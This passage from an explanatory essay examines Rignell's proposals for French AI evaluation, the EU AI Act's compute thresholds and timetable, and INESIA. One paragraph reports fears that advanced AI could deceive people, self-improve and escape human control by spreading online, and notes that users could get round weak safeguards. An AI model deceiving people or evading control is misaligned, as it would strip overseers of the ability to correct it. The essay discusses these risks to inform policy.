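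The Act's definition of a general-purpose model refers to the range of tasks the model can perform competently, which is close to Rignell's idea. In practice, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 start with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Their rough indicator is that a model was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines exclude a model that only transcribes speech, as Rignell wanted.

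The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A common estimate of the total is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. In January 2024 Rignell wrote that the threshold matched the two or three most powerful models of the time. The US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10^26.

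A compute threshold has practical advantages over Rignell's tests. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, while a capability test needs a finished model and soon becomes too easy. But compute is only a rough guide to capability, because a developer who finds a more efficient training method can build an equally capable model with fewer operations, which may fall below the threshold.

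Under the Act, compute is the usual starting point, but capability tests of the kind Rignell wanted can still decide a case. The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing a systemic risk on other grounds, including its benchmark performance and number of users. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model does not pose such a risk.

### The timetable in late 2026

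The Act entered into force in August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. In July 2026, shortly before the first duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply, the EU amended the Act to postpone them.

| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans, for example on social scoring |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those developers |
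| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law, originally due in August 2027 |

The rules that France resisted in 2023 are already in force, but the high-risk duties at the centre of the 2021 draft have been postponed, partly because technical standards were late. In 2023 Rignell called the standards bodies' original deadline of mid-2025 "particularly short". France now has until December 2027 to hold the mock audits he proposed for the main high-risk uses.

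## The 2024 proposal for a French AI authority

The AI Act requires every member state to name national authorities to enforce it. In January 2024, a month after the political agreement on the Act, Rignell argued that France had nobody ready to do this. In his second AI paper for the Institut Montaigne, he asked the government to set up an evaluation centre within six months and later turn it into an independent authority created by law.

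### The quarrel over AI risk

Rignell found the 2023 debate on AI risk unusually heated and hard to follow, because groups with different worries were competing for attention and money. Researchers in "AI ethics" worry about harm that AI already does, such as discrimination and false information. In May 2023, for example, an American lawyer filed a brief that cited six court rulings ChatGPT had invented. A newer group of researchers and entrepreneurs fears catastrophes that would threaten national security, mostly from systems that nobody has built yet. Others care most about who leads the technology. The United States worries about China, and France about depending on foreign suppliers.

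Some of these groups think the mere possibility of systems more capable than humans within two to ten years justifies serious concern, while others are confident that such systems are decades away or would pose no significant risk.

They also disagree about how much future generations count. Rignell traces this dispute to effective altruism, a movement with roots in Oxford that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good. Its thinkers began with global health and poverty and moved on to catastrophic risks. Some then argued that future lives matter as much as present ones, or nearly as much, a view known as longtermism. Longtermists think a disaster that ended humanity would be far worse than one that killed most people but left survivors to rebuild. But the dispute matters less than it seems, because anyone who expects a catastrophe within ten years has reason to fear for people already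 alive.

When the heads of OpenAI or Anthropic warn of catastrophe, some critics suspect them of wanting rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Others think the executives want to persuade regulators that only the leading companies understand AI well enough to police it. Rignell replies that several independent scientists, who have no such interest, are sincerely worried.

He considers all three concerns legitimate and wants policies that address each. He points out that the White House was already doing this. It restricted chip exports to China, required developers of the largest models to report on their safety measures, and warned about AI's present effects on democracy.

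In *ChatGPT, et après ?*, a report for the French parliament's science office, Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin (2024) later sorted opinion by degree of alarm instead, from "techno-pessimists" to "techno-optimists". They reasoned that human-level general AI is possible but not certain, so an existential catastrophe is even less likely. If the chance of such AI were 50% and the chance that it then proved catastrophic were 10%, the overall risk would be 5%, which is still higher than any nuclear regulator would accept when licensing a reactor.

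### What Rignell claims about extreme risk

Rignell writes that the models of the time posed no "existential" risk to humanity, but that more capable systems, which might appear soon, could be dangerous. He mostly attributes this concern to others and gives no probability. Security specialists worry most about AI that can design weapons of mass destruction, hack into computers and spread between them, improve itself, or deceive people. Some fear that a system with all these abilities could spread online like a virus and escape human control. Rignell adds that existing models had weak safeguards that users could get round.

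Rignell's evidence for rapid progress is mixed. GPT-4 beat 80% of candidates on the quantitative part of the GRE, an American graduate school admissions test, while its predecessor had beaten only 25%. In his summary, he restates such results as an IQ higher than that of 80% to 99% of the population. The test cannot support that claim, because graduate school applicants are not representative of the population, and a model that does well on exams may do poorly at other work.

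He also reproduces a chart on which some abilities appear abruptly once training passes about 10^22 to 10^23 operations, and infers that larger models may gain further abilities that nobody planned. But part of such a jump can come from the scoring. If a model earns a mark only when it gets all five digits of a sum right, then as its chance of getting each digit right rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its score rises from 3% to 33% to 77%. An evaluator who marked each digit separately would have seen the improvement coming. This weakens the claim that abilities arrive without warning, but it also shows why good tests matter.

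### Why evaluation comes first

Rignell puts evaluation at the centre of AI governance because governments can use it with or without a law. In late 2023 Britain and the United States were preparing to test the most capable models without setting binding limits on them in advance, while the EU and China preferred binding rules. Where there are no strict rules, tests provide a minimum safety net because a government that finds an unacceptable risk can still step in, though they offer much less protection if it has no legal power to stop a release. Regulators that do have strict rules can use tests to learn what the newest models can do and update the rules as the technology changes.

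He also hoped that evaluation would slow the race between developers. Suppose two companies are about to release similar models, and thorough testing takes six months. Neither falls behind if both test, but a company that tests alone loses six months of sales to the other, so each has a reason to skip the tests whatever its rival does. Countries face the same problem. Rignell proposed that several governments test models before release, which would make developers more careful and increase the pressure on any whose model looked dangerous.

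The beginnings of such a system existed. At the first global AI summit, held in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries promised to identify the risks of AI and govern it according to those risks. Eight companies, including OpenAI and Mistral AI, agreed to let a group of governments that included France's test their models before release. The agreement was voluntary, so a company that feared a bad result could still refuse testing.

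The new AI safety institutes were to do much of the testing. The American one was part of NIST, the national standards institute, while Singapore's was a sandbox run by its digital regulator. The institutes would develop tests for dangerous abilities, share results and help companies find faults in their own models. Rignell wanted France to join them quickly, since it had signed up to the testing agreement but had no institute to do the tests.

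### A method from industry

Makers of cars, aircraft and medicines have assessed risks for decades. Rignell describes one of their methods, called AMDEC in French and failure mode, effects and criticality analysis in English. A team of engineers, users and safety experts lists the ways in which a product could fail, then scores each one:

criticality = frequency × severity × detection

A high detection score means the failure is hard to notice. If the criticality exceeds a preset threshold, the team has to change the design or add a check.

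Suppose a hospital assesses software that reads chest X-rays, using scores from 1 to 10 and a threshold of 100. The software sometimes misses a small tumour, which the hospital scores at 3 for frequency, 9 for severity and 7 for detection. The product is 189, which is over the threshold. The hospital then has a radiologist read every scan as well, which cuts the detection score to 3 and the product to 81.

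The formula can rank a very rare catastrophe below a frequent nuisance, a weakness that Rignell does not discuss. The catastrophe might score 1 × 10 × 5 = 50, and the nuisance 8 × 3 × 3 = 72. A regulator worried about extreme risks would therefore need a separate limit for the most severe failures.

No team could draw up such a list of failures for a general-purpose system, because it has no fixed use. The severity of an error also depends on the use, since a wrong number does far more harm in a prescription than in a pub quiz. Rignell acknowledged that no systematic method yet existed for such systems.

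Meanwhile, the companies were writing their own rules. Only Anthropic had published a detailed policy for increasingly capable models. The policy sorted models into safety levels, each with stricter precautions than the last, and was inspired by American rules for handling dangerous biological material. Rignell objected that such policies were left to the companies' discretion, did not draw on established risk management and did not make clear how much risk was acceptable. He wanted independent outsiders to carry out the assessments instead of the companies.

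### From evaluation centre to authority

The evaluation centre was due to open in the first half of 2024. Rignell suggested LNE, the national testing laboratory, as its host. LNE already had about 15 specialists in AI evaluation, had taken part in European work on standards, and was used to dealing with companies and academics. Researchers from public institutes such as Inria would support it.

He wanted at least 50 to 60 full-time staff. Forty to fifty of them would evaluate the safety and cybersecurity of AI, including frontier AI (the most capable current general-purpose models), and keep the French security and intelligence services informed. The centre would coordinate France's position in the bodies that write AI standards. The other ten staff would run a regulatory sandbox and help companies comply with the AI Act, partly by finding them trustworthy private auditors.

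Rignell had called all three concerns about AI legitimate, but about four-fifths of these staff would work on safety and cybersecurity. He left most research on AI's effects on society to others, such as the Institut IA et Société, which had opened in December 2023.

Helping companies fits poorly with testing models. Rignell wrote that the help would give French AI firms a financial and regulatory advantage over large foreign ones. An American developer might hesitate to hand an unreleased model to an organisation that was also helping its French competitors.

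In the second step, Parliament would turn the centre into an independent administrative authority. The authority would keep the centre's staff, budget and missions, and gain the power to regulate. It would supervise general-purpose systems directly and help existing regulators with systems built for a single use, such as medical devices. Rignell insisted on independence because a government that wants its country to lead in AI may play down the risks, or stop paying for evaluation, once the risks get in the way of progress. He therefore rejected a government agency modelled on ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency.

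Rignell expected people to object that France already has too many public bodies. He replied that he was bringing scattered experts together inside an existing organisation, not creating another entity. That is a good answer for the centre but not for the authority, which would be a new body with its own law.

He gave no total cost. If each employee cost €100,000 a year, the staff would cost €5 million to €6 million a year, before any spending on computing. That is far less than the £100 million a year he reported for Britain's institute, but about half of the €12 million he gave as LNE's entire annual budget. He suggested that the centre could eventually charge for some evaluations, as LNE does. Fees would save public money, but they would also give the evaluator a reason to please its customers.

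### The nuclear comparison

Rignell took nuclear safety as an example of what a French authority can achieve. The regulator, ASN, had 516 staff and a budget of €68 million. It relied on a separate expert institute, IRSN, which had a budget of €288 million and spent €83.5 million of that on technical support for ASN. Most of the money therefore went to research and evaluation rather than to regulation.

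He called the comparison limited because AI in France had neither dedicated infrastructure nor a direct industrial footprint like nuclear power's. Another difference is that ASN's inspectors could visit every French reactor, whereas foreign companies develop most frontier models abroad.

In December 2023, the month before the paper appeared, the government had proposed merging the two bodies in Rignell's example. They became a single authority, ASNR, on 1 January 2025, which ended the separation between regulator and expert institute that he had described. The merger does little to weaken his own proposal, since his authority would have absorbed the evaluation centre and done both jobs itself. But critics of the merger objected that experts employed by a regulator may find it harder to contradict it in public, and the same objection could also be made to his proposal.

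### INESIA

Rignell wanted the centre to be ready for the AI summit France was due to host in late 2024, where he hoped for something like a "Paris Agreement" on AI. The summit took place in February 2025 and ended with a non-binding declaration, which the United States and Britain did not sign.

On 31 January, just before the summit, the government launched INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security. According to LNE (2025), its members are LNE itself, ANSSI, Inria and PEReN, a team of state experts who help regulators with digital technology. The institute is meant to evaluate the performance and reliability of AI models, make advanced models more secure and support regulation. Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) says it was created to bring together existing bodies. The government did not give it a separate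 legal status. The government called it a first in Europe in the Comité interministériel de l’Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), although Britain already had a similar institute.

INESIA resembles the evaluation centre, although it came at least seven months later than Rignell wanted. It lacks the independence he wanted for the eventual authority. The government runs it through the SGDSN, which coordinates defence and security for the prime minister and oversees ANSSI, and the DGE, the economy ministry's department for business. The DGE's job includes helping French AI companies to grow, which is the conflict of interest that worried Rignell.

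By mid-2025 the state had still committed none of its planned evaluation budget. In September 2026 Inria announced a €13.5 million research programme on the safety and reliability of AI systems, according to LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026). The programme will fund work in INESIA's field, but it belongs to Inria and is not an operating budget for INESIA.

INESIA presented its research at a scientific meeting on 7 December 2026, nearly two years after its launch. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* lists work on cyberattacks, AI agents, sensitive knowledge of biology and chemistry, and the manipulation of information. ANSSI, Inria and PEReN also published a technical report on evaluating AI in cybersecurity. In 2027 the institute plans to improve evaluation methods, follow up on the diagnosis of incidents and cooperate more closely with its foreign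 counterparts on technical work.

All four subjects concern national security, according to ANSSI, though the results also support the application of the AI Act. The institute has made visible progress on the first of Rignell's missions, testing advanced models, but neither the four subjects nor the plans for 2027 include his programme to help companies with compliance. The same day, Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) described France as far behind the United States and China in building models and now seeking influence through AI security, much as Rignell had recommended in April 2023.

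### Who enforces the AI Act in France

France chose to enforce the AI Act through existing regulators rather than a single new authority. In September 2025, a month after the Act's deadline for naming authorities, the government published a plan that divided the work by subject. The consumer protection agency, DGCCRF, would coordinate. The data protection authority, CNIL, would cover many uses of biometric data, and the banking supervisor, ACPR, would cover credit scoring. ANSSI and PEReN would provide technical help. The plan needed legislation to take effect.

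This arrangement uses what each regulator already knows and spares France the cost of another institution. But a company whose product falls under several regulators may have to deal with all of them, and Rignell had wanted companies to have a single point of contact for managing risk.

A harder problem for Rignell's proposed authority is its overlap with the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models. He expected the French body to share information and good practice with the office. He also thought France needed its own expertise to advise the government and keep compliance costs down for start-ups. These are good reasons for a national evaluation centre, but not for a second regulator of the same models. The final Act gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties of these models' developers, so a French authority could test a model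 from OpenAI or Mistral AI but could not fine either company for breaching those duties.

### Did officials use the paper?

The Institut Montaigne thanked 49 people for their help with Rignell's work, including an adviser to President Macron, the digital minister's chief of staff, and staff of the DGE, Inria and the CNIL. It also thanked Guillaume Avrin, the national AI coordinator, who had previously run AI evaluation at LNE, and Anne Bouverot, who was then co-chairing the government's AI commission.

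Igor Carron, then co-chief executive of LightOn, was also on the list. Rignell later joined LightOn. The compliance programme would have helped companies like LightOn, but Carron's inclusion does not show that he influenced the recommendations.

The officials' names also don't show that the government used the paper. Neither LNE nor ANSSI credits the paper in its description of INESIA, and the government had other reasons to create the institute. Britain and the United States already had similar ones, and France was about to host their representatives at an AI summit.
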